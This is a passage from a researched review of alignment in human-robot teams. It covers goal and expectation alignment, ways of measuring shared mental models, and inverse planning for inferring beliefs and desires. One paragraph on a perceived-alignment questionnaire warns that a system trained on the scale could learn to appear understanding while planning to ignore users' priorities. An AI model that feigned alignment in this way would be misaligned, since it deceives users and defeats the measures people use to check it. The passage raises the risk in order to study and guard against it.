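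So far the robot has known the person's values from the start, but false beliefs can also make those values harder to learn. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) argues that research on value alignment has concentrated on how hard it is to write a good reward function and has overlooked a more basic problem. What a person tells a robot about her objectives depends on what she thinks the robot can do and how she expects it to behave. To isolate this problem, the paper replaces reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end of the task.

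"Aligning Human and Robot Mental Models: Beliefs, Desires and Intentions" gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses poor-quality leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. She expected good tea, but she forgot to say so, or it didn't occur to her that the robot might use anything else. She also gives the robot a plan to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good leaves and make the tea, but she doesn't know that it can't climb ladders.

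The robot can't carry out her plan, but it can still learn from it. It works out what would be true at the end if the plan went as she imagines. Call this set of facts $S$. If $G^H$ is the goal she stated and $G^*$ is the goal she really has, then

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S$$

$S$ includes the good tea leaves, which she cares about, but also the fact that the robot used a ladder, which she probably doesn't care about. If the robot can find a way to make everything in $S$ true, it does so without asking her. Otherwise it asks her about individual facts. Asking whether tea is all she wants wouldn't work, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise. She would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, but she can easily answer if the robot asks whether she would mind tea without it.

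To decide what to ask first, the robot estimates which answers would do most to settle whether it can achieve her goal. Part of this is the probability that she cares about a given fact $f$:

$$P(f \in G^*) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\pi_f)|\big)$$

$C$ is the number of steps in a plan, and $\pi^H$ is the plan she gave. $\pi_f$ is the shortest plan that would achieve both her stated goal and $f$ if the robot were as she imagines it, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably she chooses well. Someone who just wanted tea wouldn't send a robot up a ladder, so the detour suggests she wants something the ladder would make possible. The robot stops asking when she insists on something it can't achieve, or when it finds a plan that covers everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about.

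In the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask anything because it could achieve everything the person expected. In eight of the other 12, it asked more than 80% of the possible questions on average. One problem took about 29 questions, which few people would put up with.

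The person in these tests was simulated. The researchers produced her stated goal by randomly deleting an item from her true goal, and separately gave her a false picture of the robot by deleting some of the conditions and effects of its actions. The results therefore show that a robot can recover a goal from someone with false beliefs about the robot, but not how often such beliefs lead people to misstate their goals.

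The robot also started with a complete copy of the person's picture of it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the same assumption in related work on explanation "not realistic" for robots that assist people, because people would find it cumbersome to supply their entire mental model.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, make the stronger claim that sometimes no reward function is right for both the robot and its supervisor. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but its supervisor believes the reverse. She would therefore approve only reward functions that make the robot press the unsafe switch. The paper concludes that the robot should look for the outcome she expected, rather than for her "true" reward function.

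The example works only because its rewards attach to taking an action in a state. The robot can't act once it has reached an end state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If she could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would suit both her model and the robot's, and sharing it would be enough. But in most tasks nobody can list every outcome that matters, and Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may leave out the ones they wrongly think impossible. For example, a searcher who doesn't know the robot can break through a partition wall won't tell it not to.

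They tested their method in simulated grid worlds where the person was wrong about things like obstacles and which doors the robot could use. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a person writes as a clue to the one she really has. The simplified method violated between about one and six of her expectations per problem on average. Theirs violated none, after asking between about one and 14 questions on average. Only their robot could ask questions, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from modelling her beliefs.

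### What should a robot align with?

Philosophers have mostly asked which of a person's conflicting attitudes an AI system should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six candidates and finds problems with all of them.

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take her too literally, as when King Midas got the golden touch he had asked for. |
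| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | She may be misinformed, irrational or malicious, and she can't direct a fast system at every moment. |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | People choose things that harm them or others, and those who have little learn to want little. |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm. |
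| Interests | What is objectively best for her | What is best for her may be wrong, as stealing usually is. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to decide which values, and who gets to choose them. |

Gabriel still prefers values. Moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by having a system follow people's directions unless this would harm someone else. When a decision affects a group, principles can include rights and fairness, whereas simple maximisation would only add up everyone's well-being. They can also cover what people's wishes and interests may leave out, such as the welfare of animals and people not yet born.

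Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They adopted Gabriel's list and, like him, took human values as the goal. But they also want people to adapt to AI by learning to understand and criticise it and changing how they work with it. About half of their framework therefore concerns what people believe about AI and how they act on it.

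Gabriel's ranking matters less for human-robot teams than it might seem. He uses "intention" to mean what someone has in mind when she makes a request, which is not Bratman's sense of the word. He is also asking what should govern the system's conduct, and a robot that gave a searcher's plans no authority would still need to know them to avoid colliding with her in a doorway. His complaint that intentions can be misinformed is a good reason to pay attention to beliefs. The person who intends to start with room A is misinformed in this way, and the robot can't tell unless it has some idea of what she believes.

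Some of the disagreement is about what "value alignment" means. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow. One of its six themes was teamwork between people and artificial agents, including how teammates communicate what they perceive. Under a broad enough definition, agreeing about where the casualty is might count as value alignment, but adopting that definition would not stop the searchers from starting with the wrong room.

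In "Human-robot teams depend on alignment" (*Nature Electronics*, August 2026), Monash University roboticist Dana Kulić and her colleagues consider alignment in terms of what teams need. According to CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency, they want teammates to share an up-to-date understanding of what each can and can't do, of the task and situation, and of their roles and timing. Most of these are beliefs, while roles and timing belong to intentions. Values play a smaller part, although robots may have to take people's priorities into account.

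Kulić and colleagues argue that a team has to keep restoring its alignment because conditions change during a job. They don't recommend telling everyone everything, since unnecessary messages distract people and add to their workload. They also think researchers still need to find out when misalignment matters and how much alignment different tasks require.

Two agents can agree on who does what and still get in each other's way if their timing is off. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez studied timing using Overcooked, a game in which partners cook and deliver onion soup under time pressure. In one study, people played with an AI that acted on every frame of the game. In a second study, the researchers slowed the AI to the pace of human players but kept its policy the same. The two studies therefore differed mainly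 in the AI's speed and in who took part. They conclude that good collaboration depends on when partners act as well as on what they do.

### Are beliefs and intentions only means?

A defender of value alignment can accept the arithmetic and still deny that beliefs and intentions need to be aligned separately. A robot that wants the casualty found quickly will look for evidence, share it and arrange who goes where, because this helps find the casualty. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that people often think of goals as strategies for pursuing values, and the same seems true of plans. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) suggests that alignment with instructions and intentions may be a "stepping stone" to alignment with values. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives this view some formal support, since the shared reward is enough to motivate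 both teaching and learning.

The objection seems right that matching beliefs matter only when they help with the task. If two searchers can each take a room, they don't need to agree about the building. But it is much less clear that the right values will lead to the right beliefs.

Suppose the person is leading in the earlier search, where they have to move together. A robot with the right values will consider what information is worth getting. Her report would not change its own choice of room, because it is only two-to-one evidence and leaves B at least four times as likely as A whichever room it favours. Telling her about the sensor reading would raise the value of the search from 5.2 to 8.8. But if the robot assumes that she has already seen the reading, it has no reason to interrupt her. The team then loses 3.6 because the robot is wrong about what she believes, even though its values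 are perfect and it is right about which room to try first.

Telling her about the reading may not be enough either, because she may suspect that the robot has picked up a hot pipe. Her own report favours A by two to one, so she will switch to B only if she thinks the reading favours B by more than two to one. If she thinks it favours B by only 1.5 to one, she will still start with A. The robot then has to find out why she doubts the reading and give her a reason to trust it, and wanting to find the casualty doesn't by itself give it the ability to do so.

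The person also has the right values, but they don't protect her from this kind of mistake. She can't ask about a limitation she has no reason to suspect, such as a robot's inability to climb ladders. The robot may have to notice the mistake, and to do that it needs a model of her mistaken model. Mechergui and Sreedharan simply gave their robot this model.

A capable enough robot might learn to model a person's errors and explain itself because its values gave it a reason to. If so, designers could concentrate on values. But the robot would then have a working theory of mind and a way of making itself understood, as well as the right values. With current robots, someone has to build or train these abilities and check that they work, unless experiments show that robots can do without modelling minds at all.

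Even ideal reasoners would have trouble with the coin flips, because neither could work out which room the other had picked. A short radio message from the robot would solve this if it sent the message before the human went through a door and she took it as a commitment rather than a suggestion.

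## How can agreement between mental models be measured?

In the search of the damaged building, the person put the probability that the casualty was in room B at 1/3 and the robot put it at 8/9. Neither knew the other's figure. Researchers studying a real team may be able to read the robot's figure from its memory, but they have to work out the person's from what she says or does.

When researchers measure a person's mental model, the result is their own model of it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* takes this distinction between a mental model and a researcher's model of it from Donald Norman, and adds that most researchers prefer to measure what people expect to happen rather than how they picture it. By that measure, two searchers agree if they give the same answers, even if one imagines a floor plan and the other remembers a list of rooms.

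### Beliefs about the task and the situation

Studies of human teams most often map how each member connects the concepts in a task. In concept mapping, each member draws links between terms such as "smoke", "scanner failure" and "collapse". In another method, each member rates how closely every pair of terms is related, which takes 45 ratings for ten terms, and a program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network. Pathfinder drops the direct link between two terms if a chain of closer links already connects them.

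Researchers then count the links that two people share. Suppose one searcher links smoke to scanner failure, creaking to collapse, and heat to a casualty. Her teammate draws the same first two links but connects heat to fire. Together they drew four different links, two of which they share. Researchers can also compare each map with one drawn by an expert.

These maps capture lasting knowledge. To find out what someone knows at a given moment, researchers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed for simulated tasks. They freeze the simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask questions, then score the answers against the simulator's record. In the search, they might cover all three levels of situation awareness by asking which rooms the robot has checked, whether the ceiling in room B is safe, and where the robot will go next.

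Many studies ask such questions instead of measuring mental models directly, which makes a wrong answer ambiguous. A searcher who doesn't know that the robot has left room A may misunderstand how the robot works, or she may have been looking the other way when it left.

Robots can't take all of these tests. A robot that stores facts as logical statements can produce something like a concept map, but a deep neural network generally can't. Direct questions about the task are probably the easiest for both to answer, but yes-or-no scoring discards information. If one robot assigns a probability of 0.55 to the casualty being in room B and another assigns 0.95, both answer yes when asked whether the casualty is there. A squared-error score distinguishes them. If the casualty is in B, the errors are $(1-0.55)^2 \approx 0.20$ and $(1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$.

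### Similarity and accuracy

Suppose two teams of two answer five yes-or-no questions about the building, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Do the stairs hold? Is the door to room A open? Is there gas in the basement? Is the casualty in room B? Is the ceiling in room B sound?

| | Stairs | Door | Gas | Casualty in B | Ceiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Team one, both members | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
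| Team two, first member | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Team two, second member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 |

The members of team one agree on all five facts but are right about only three, so their similarity is 5/5 and their accuracy is 3/5. Team two has a similarity of 3/5, and each member has an accuracy of 4/5. A researcher who measured only similarity would prefer team one, even though both of its members are about to walk under a ceiling that won't hold.

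Team two also does better on the psychologist Nancy Cooke's measure of knowledge distribution, which counts the facts that at least one member knows. Team two scores 5/5 and team one 3/5. If the members of team two compare their beliefs, they will find that they disagree about the gas and the ceiling, so they will know what to check, even if they don't know who is right. Comparing beliefs wouldn't reveal any disagreement in team one.

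Some researchers nevertheless leave accuracy out of their definition of a shared mental model. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues define it purely by whether two models give the same answers. This makes sense for conventions. People avoid collisions in a corridor if everyone passes on the right, and passing on the left would work just as well. The definition makes less sense for physical facts, such as whether a ceiling is safe, because two models can agree and both be wrong. It also fits robots badly, because much of a robot's behaviour is fixed. If a robot always finishes a scan before answering the radio, its human teammate has to learn that, because the two can't settle on a different convention.

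Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which nobody does in a real collapsed building until the search is over. Researchers therefore have to use a simulation or treat an expert's answers as correct, though the expert may be wrong. They also have to decide what each team member needs to know. Cooke suggests testing each member on her own role and, separately, on her teammates' roles. A robot that can't treat injuries doesn't need to know how to set a broken leg, but it should probably know that its partner needs both hands to set one.

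### What each believes about the other

Similarity and accuracy don't measure whether teammates know where they disagree. Researchers can test this by asking the first member of team two to predict her partner's five answers. She gets three right if she assumes that her partner thinks as she does, and all five if she knows that her partner is worried about gas and distrusts the ceiling. The team's similarity is 3/5 and its accuracy 4/5 in both cases, but in the second case she can anticipate that her partner will refuse to enter room B.

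So second-order beliefs need a third score. If $y_k$ is the partner's answer to question $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is her prediction of it, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = y_k]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Each pair has two such scores, because she may understand her partner better than her partner understands her.

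A high score can be misleading when teammates agree. Someone who always expects her partner to share her views gets a score equal to their similarity. In team one, she would score 5/5 without knowing anything about her partner. Only the questions on which teammates differ show whether she can tell her partner's beliefs from her own, and team two has just two of those.

Researchers sometimes ask teammates how much they think they agree. Psychologists call this perceived mutual understanding. Teammates can overestimate or underestimate how similar their models actually are. For example, a pair with a similarity of 3/5 may think they agree completely because they never discussed the gas or the ceiling.

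Beliefs about a partner also include beliefs about its abilities. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, it assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

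A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Kelly and colleagues applied this idea to *perceived* ability and *perceived* difficulty. This lets them ask whether a person expects a partner to do well because she thinks the partner is clever or because she thinks the questions are easy for it.

In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. A third of them never saw any real scores. On average, these people estimated that another person got 0.8 more questions right than they did, and that an AI got 3.0 more.

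The other participants saw both scores after every set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. By the end, those with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI partner about 0.6 questions better than a human one, although the researchers had picked AI and human partners with similar scores. The language models were early ones, so the sizes of these gaps are now mostly of historical interest. The method remains more useful because it compares what people expect of their partner with what the partner then does.

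### Values

The Scout game scored values with Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the weights. Two agents can have the same order and still make opposite choices. Suppose that one gives four goals weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and the other gives them 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Tau is 1, its highest possible value. Now let one route achieve only the first goal and another route achieve the other three:

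| Weights | Value of the first goal alone | Value of the other three together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Tau can also exaggerate a difference. Swapping the first two weights in the top row gives 0.26, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22. This lowers tau to 0.67, but the two sets of weights would lead to different choices only when the options were nearly tied.

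Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four ways to measure how well a person understands a robot's reward function. They call anything that the function gives weight to a feature. Two of the measures concern features and their weights directly:

- In the free-response measure, she describes in her own words what the robot cares about and how much.
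- In feature sub-selection, she picks the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and assigns weights.

The other two concern behaviour:

- In preference elicitation, she sees several possible courses of action and picks the one the robot's reward function rates highest. Her score is the share she gets right.
- In best demonstration, she shows what she thinks the robot should do, given its reward function.

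For both feature measures, researchers turn her answer into a set of features and comparisons between their weights. They then divide the number of items her set shares with the robot's by the number that appear in either set. Suppose the robot cares most about speed, then danger, then battery life. Its set has three features and three comparisons. If she names speed and danger and puts speed first, she matches three of the six items and scores 0.5. If she puts danger first, only the two features match and her comparison adds a seventh item, so she scores 0.29.

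Best demonstration compares the reward $R(\xi^H)$ of her demonstration with the reward $R(\xi^*)$ of the best possible one:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

The two kinds of measure can give very different scores, as the weights above suggest. Suppose a robot has the weights 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and the person thinks they are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. She scores a perfect 1 on both feature measures, because they compare only the order of the weights. But she would demonstrate the route that achieves the three lesser goals, which is worth 0.15 to the robot, while the best route is worth 0.85. Her best-demonstration score is therefore 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

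The formula works only with positive rewards. If every step carries a penalty, the best route might score −2 and hers −4. The formula would then give her 2, higher than the 1 for a perfect demonstration. Researchers would need to shift the rewards or divide by something else in such a task.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four such metrics on people and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. She found two: feature alignment, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment, which is how similar their resulting behaviour is. This supports the division she and Shah proposed two years earlier, and it means that researchers who report only one may miss misalignment in the other.

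Policy alignment matters especially when teammates do different jobs. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, the person and the robot chose from the same actions, so matching reward functions were enough. The paper notes that matching reward functions wouldn't be enough if the two had separate tasks, and points to a "driver's test" for value alignment that Brown, Schneider and Niekum proposed in 2020.

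*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) scores how accurately a reward function encodes a person's preferences. Practitioners who saw this score chose reward functions that improved the system's behaviour 93% of the time on average, compared with 65% for those who saw only the functions. But someone first has to rank examples of behaviour by preference, and the paper's completion times exclude this step. Participants also tended to find the score insufficient on its own. It can show that a function is wrong without showing which part is wrong, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) leaves that diagnosis to future work.

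Preferences can also mislead researchers about values. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that when people compare examples of a system's behaviour, their choices depend partly on what they believe it can do. The person who sent her robot up a ladder for better tea would probably prefer a video of it setting out with the ladder to one of it using the poor leaves. If she knew it couldn't climb, she might choose the other video, although her taste in tea would be the same. To distinguish her taste from her beliefs about the robot, researchers would have to ask what she thinks it can do as well as which video she prefers.

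### Intentions

Researchers usually measure whether one agent knows another's intentions by comparing the actions it predicts with the actions the other takes. They pause the task, ask the person what the robot will do next, and count how often she is right. They can test the robot without a pause by having it record its prediction before she moves. The comparison estimates the distance between expected and actual policies that Moorman and colleagues use to define reconciliation.

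The percentage of correct predictions depends heavily on which actions the researchers count. If the robot drives straight ahead in 90 of 100 steps and turns into a room in the other ten, someone who always predicts "straight ahead" is right 90% of the time but never knows which room it will enter. Predictions at doors are therefore much more informative.

But a correct prediction doesn't show that she knew the robot's intention, because she may have worked out its next action from its values and beliefs. Sanneman and Shah describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues that used people's predictions of a game-playing agent's actions to measure how well they understood its reward function. So prediction scores can evidently measure understanding of either intentions or rewards. One possible way to separate the two uses Bratman's point about equally attractive options. If rooms A and B look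 equally good to the robot and she still predicts its choice reliably more than half the time, she must know something about what it has decided.

Asking a person to predict the robot's next action also doesn't show whether she knows how committed it is to its plan. Suppose two robots are heading for room B. If they hear a shout from room A, one will turn back and the other will finish its scan first. Their next actions are the same until someone shouts, so researchers would have to stage the shout or ask her what each robot would do if it heard one. Sanneman and Shah mention work by Lage and colleagues that used what-if questions along with predictions, though to test people's understanding of explanations rather than of plans.

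### Disagreements in conversation

All these methods require researchers to ask questions or set up a special choice. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, instead looked for signs of disagreement in what teammates say to each other. Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which both players stood on the same tower. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far. The Photographer had powerful binoculars but needed the Spotter to say what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, talking over an audio channel.

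Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish four kinds of discrepancy:

| Discrepancy | Definition | Example from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and the other believes its negation. | She says the ceiling is sound, and he says it isn't. |
| Omission | One member's model lacks something the other believes. | He has heard about a gas leak and hasn't told her. |
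| False belief | A belief conflicts with the established facts. | She thinks the casualty is in A, but the casualty is in B. |
| Unsupported belief | Neither the facts nor the other member's model supports or contradicts a belief. | He thinks he heard tapping, and nobody can check. |

Contradictions lower similarity, and false beliefs lower accuracy. The five-question test can't measure omissions or unsupported beliefs because it has no way to record "I don't know" or "nobody knows".

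A language model helped transcribe the conversations, and people checked the transcripts. A second language model then updated a record of each player's beliefs, goals and commitments after every remark and looked for discrepancies. It found 1,447, between 44 and 176 per team. Most were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs appeared in fewer than a fifth of the observations.

The researchers predicted each team's number of discrepancies in level 4 by averaging its counts from levels 1 to 3. Predicted and actual totals correlated at 0.56 across the twenty teams (p = 0.01), so the predictions account for about 31% of the variation between teams. Omissions were the most stable from level to level. Contradictions varied more, and many teams had substantially fewer by the end.

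The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge, because some teams may have more discrepancies than others at every level. That would produce the same correlation even if early misunderstandings did not cause later ones. The difference may not matter for a supervisor deciding which team needs help, but it matters a great deal for a robot deciding which misunderstanding to correct.

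Omissions may also be common because each player starts the game with information the other needs. The method infers an omission when a player's role implies that she should know something but her remarks don't reflect it, so a player who understands but says nothing could look the same as one who never heard the information. Some omissions are also harmless.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz check their automatic detection against performance in only two teams. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 5. They call this a strong correlation, but two teams are weak evidence of one. They also report that the language model matched human annotators in a separate study, which was still under review. The four categories seem useful, but the discrepancy counts need more checking, particularly before anyone applies them to conversations between people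 and robots.

### Perceived alignment

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a system shares their values. Many write their own questions for a single study, which makes results hard to compare across studies. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard set of 13 statements that people rate from 1 to 5.

They started with 1,429 items from existing questionnaires and narrowed them to 106 by removing duplicates and irrelevant items and having seven experts rate the rest. They then collected ratings of six scenarios, including a household robot and an autonomous car, and kept 518 responses. Factor analysis again suggested two components. *Value understanding* is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user (for example, it "can put itself in my shoes"), and *value manifestation* is whether its actions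 reflect that. A second sample of 259 people confirmed this structure, with two more items removed. Answers within each component were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

The researchers also tested whether the scale could distinguish good behaviour from bad. Some participants watched a car wait for oncoming traffic before turning left, and others watched it take a risk. Some read about a travel assistant planning a budget trip to London, and others about one that picked London, Ontario and ignored the budget. Ratings of value manifestation differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the assistant. Ratings of value understanding differed by only 0.24 and 0.45, which makes sense because the scenarios varied what the systems did. A six-statement version gave similar results, except that the difference in understanding for the car was no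 longer significant.

The wording of the statements weakens the evidence for two separate components. All five statements about manifestation are negative, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", and all eight about understanding are positive. People often respond differently to negative statements regardless of topic, so the wording may account for part of the split. The good and bad systems differed much more on one component than on the other, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. A version with positive and negative statements for both components would better test whether they are separate.

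The questionnaire isn't purely about values, since one statement, that the system "understands the world around us", is closer to a question about the system's beliefs. Both components correlate with trust at about 0.6. Participants watched or read scenarios instead of working with a system. There are no norms yet, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

Above all, the scale measures *perceived* alignment, so a robot that nods and repeats a user's priorities could score well while planning to ignore them. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might use the scale to train AI systems, but warn that a system could then learn merely to appear understanding. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour.

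### How measuring changes the answers

Asking people questions can change what they think. Someone who hears "how fast can the car accelerate?" may conclude that acceleration is important, and someone asked how trustworthy an AI is may become more suspicious of it. Questions about second-order beliefs are especially risky. If researchers pause a simulated search to ask a person whether her robot teammate knows that the ceiling is weak, they suggest to her that it might not. She may radio the robot as soon as the simulation restarts, and the measurement would then improve the team's performance.

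In the Scout game, repeated questions about the scouts' values did not by themselves improve participants' estimates of those values, although they may have made some participants pay more attention to the explanations. Researchers could check whether the questions have an effect by questioning some teams only after the task ends.

People also don't have reliable access to their own reasoning, so they can misreport it. Watching what they do avoids this problem, but a tired or overloaded searcher may choose the wrong door despite knowing which one is right. Either method can also miss things the researchers didn't think to look for. It therefore helps to use both and investigate when their results differ. For example, if the searcher describes the robot's priorities correctly but predicts the wrong route, she may not understand how those priorities affect its route.

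Some studies don't measure agreement. One from 1999 gave teammates shared displays and treated these as giving them a shared model of the task. The 2022 review of shared mental models found no study that had measured both the human and the AI members of a team. The Scout game, published the same year, scored agreement in both directions, but only on values.

### Components without a validated measure

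Existing measures cover values best. Sanneman's metrics measure how well a person's values or behaviour match a robot's, and the new scale measures how aligned the robot seems. Feature sub-selection can't detect a goal that isn't on the list, but the free-response measure can if the person thinks to mention it. Methods for measuring beliefs about the task have long been used in human teams, but less so with robots.

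Intentions appear to have no validated measure of their own. Prediction tests are easy to run, but they don't separate intentions from values and beliefs, and rarely show what would make an agent change its plan. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz track goals and commitments, but they sort discrepancies by kind of mismatch, so the same count can include both conflicting plans and disagreements about facts.

Second-order beliefs present a similar problem. The third score in the five-question example is simple to calculate, but showing that it measures anything beyond similarity would require a study that collects both teammates' answers and predictions. Researchers would also have to build a robot that records its estimate of its partner's beliefs.

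## How can a robot work out what a person believes, wants and intends?

A robot has to estimate its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly from what she does and what she could have seen or heard, because it can't stop a search every few minutes to question her.

### Working backwards from actions

One action can have many explanations. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand, or she may just be behaving erratically.

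Their method, inverse planning, assumes that people choose roughly efficient ways to get what they want, given what they believe. A planner uses this assumption to get from beliefs and desires to actions. An observer can use it in the opposite direction, with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{belief}, \text{desire} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief}, \text{desire})\; P(\text{belief}, \text{desire})$$

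The first term on the right is how likely a sensible person with that belief and desire is to act this way. The second is how plausible that combination of belief and desire was before she acted.

Suppose the robot sees its partner walking towards room A. She may think the casualty is in there and want to reach him, or she may think he is elsewhere and want the first-aid kit that hangs by its door. The robot starts with probabilities of 0.7 for the first explanation and 0.3 for the second. The walk is equally likely under both, so seeing it doesn't change these probabilities.

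She then passes the kit without taking it. Someone looking for the casualty would do this with probability 0.95, and someone who came for the kit with probability 0.05. The first explanation now has a probability of

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.665}{0.680} \approx 0.98$$

This assumes that she saw the kit. If smoke gives her only an even chance of seeing it, and she always walks past when she doesn't, she would pass it with probability 0.525 if she came for the kit and 0.975 if she were looking for the casualty. The probability that she is looking for the casualty then rises only to 0.81. To interpret what she does, the robot also has to estimate what she can see.

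### The food-truck experiments

The 2009 models assumed that the person knew everything relevant about her surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. Its model, Bayesian theory of mind, is a theory of how people interpret each other.

In the main example, a hungry student can choose from up to two food trucks, which may be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. He sees the Korean truck parked nearby but walks past it and around a building to check the other parking space. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

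For a single action $A$, the model works as follows. Let $S$ be the situation, $V$ what the student sees, $D$ his desires, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ his beliefs before and after looking. Then

$$P(B_0, B_1, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\; P(V \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

The rightmost term is the observer's initial guess about the student's beliefs, desires and surroundings. From right to left, the remaining terms give what the student can see from where he stands, how this should change his beliefs, and how likely he is to act as he did. Each step he walks counts slightly against a route, so a long detour suggests a strong preference.

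In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. In the second, 176 people had to use the path of someone who could see three food carts to work out where each cart was, without seeing the carts themselves. Baker and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

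| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

These figures are for individual scenes. Averaging similar scenes in the first experiment raised the full model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

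A model that couldn't represent false beliefs also did worse at inferring desires. This supports the worry that a robot will misread a person's values if it assumes she shares its beliefs. The movement-only model matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model, but the researchers had to fit it separately to each experiment, and it did much worse elsewhere.

The result about the hidden carts may be the most useful one for a search team. If the robot sees its partner look into room B and leave at once, it learns something about a room it has never entered.

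The correlations show that the model's inferences agree with human observers' judgments, but not whether either are correct, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues suspect that people plan well when they walk towards something they want, but that observers also expect rationality in situations where people don't plan well. A robot with this model would make the same mistake. For instance, it might infer that its partner had a reason for taking a wrong turn when she was just exhausted.

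### Breaking a tie

A strong belief and a weak desire can also lead to the same action as a weak belief and a strong desire. Suppose a searcher makes a detour to a storeroom. She may think there is a 0.9 chance of finding a torch there, which is worth 3 to her, or a 0.3 chance of finding a radio, which is worth 9. The expected value is 2.7 in both cases, so she would make the same detour, and the robot can't tell from it which item she is looking for.

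Observing more actions helps the robot only if the explanations predict different actions. The robot learns nothing about whether she wants the kit if she takes ten more steps towards room A, but it learns a lot if she takes one step past the room. Her gaze may help the robot tell the explanations apart sooner, since someone who wants the kit is more likely to look for it. But people also glance at things they don't want, so a single glance should shift the probabilities less than walking past the room does.

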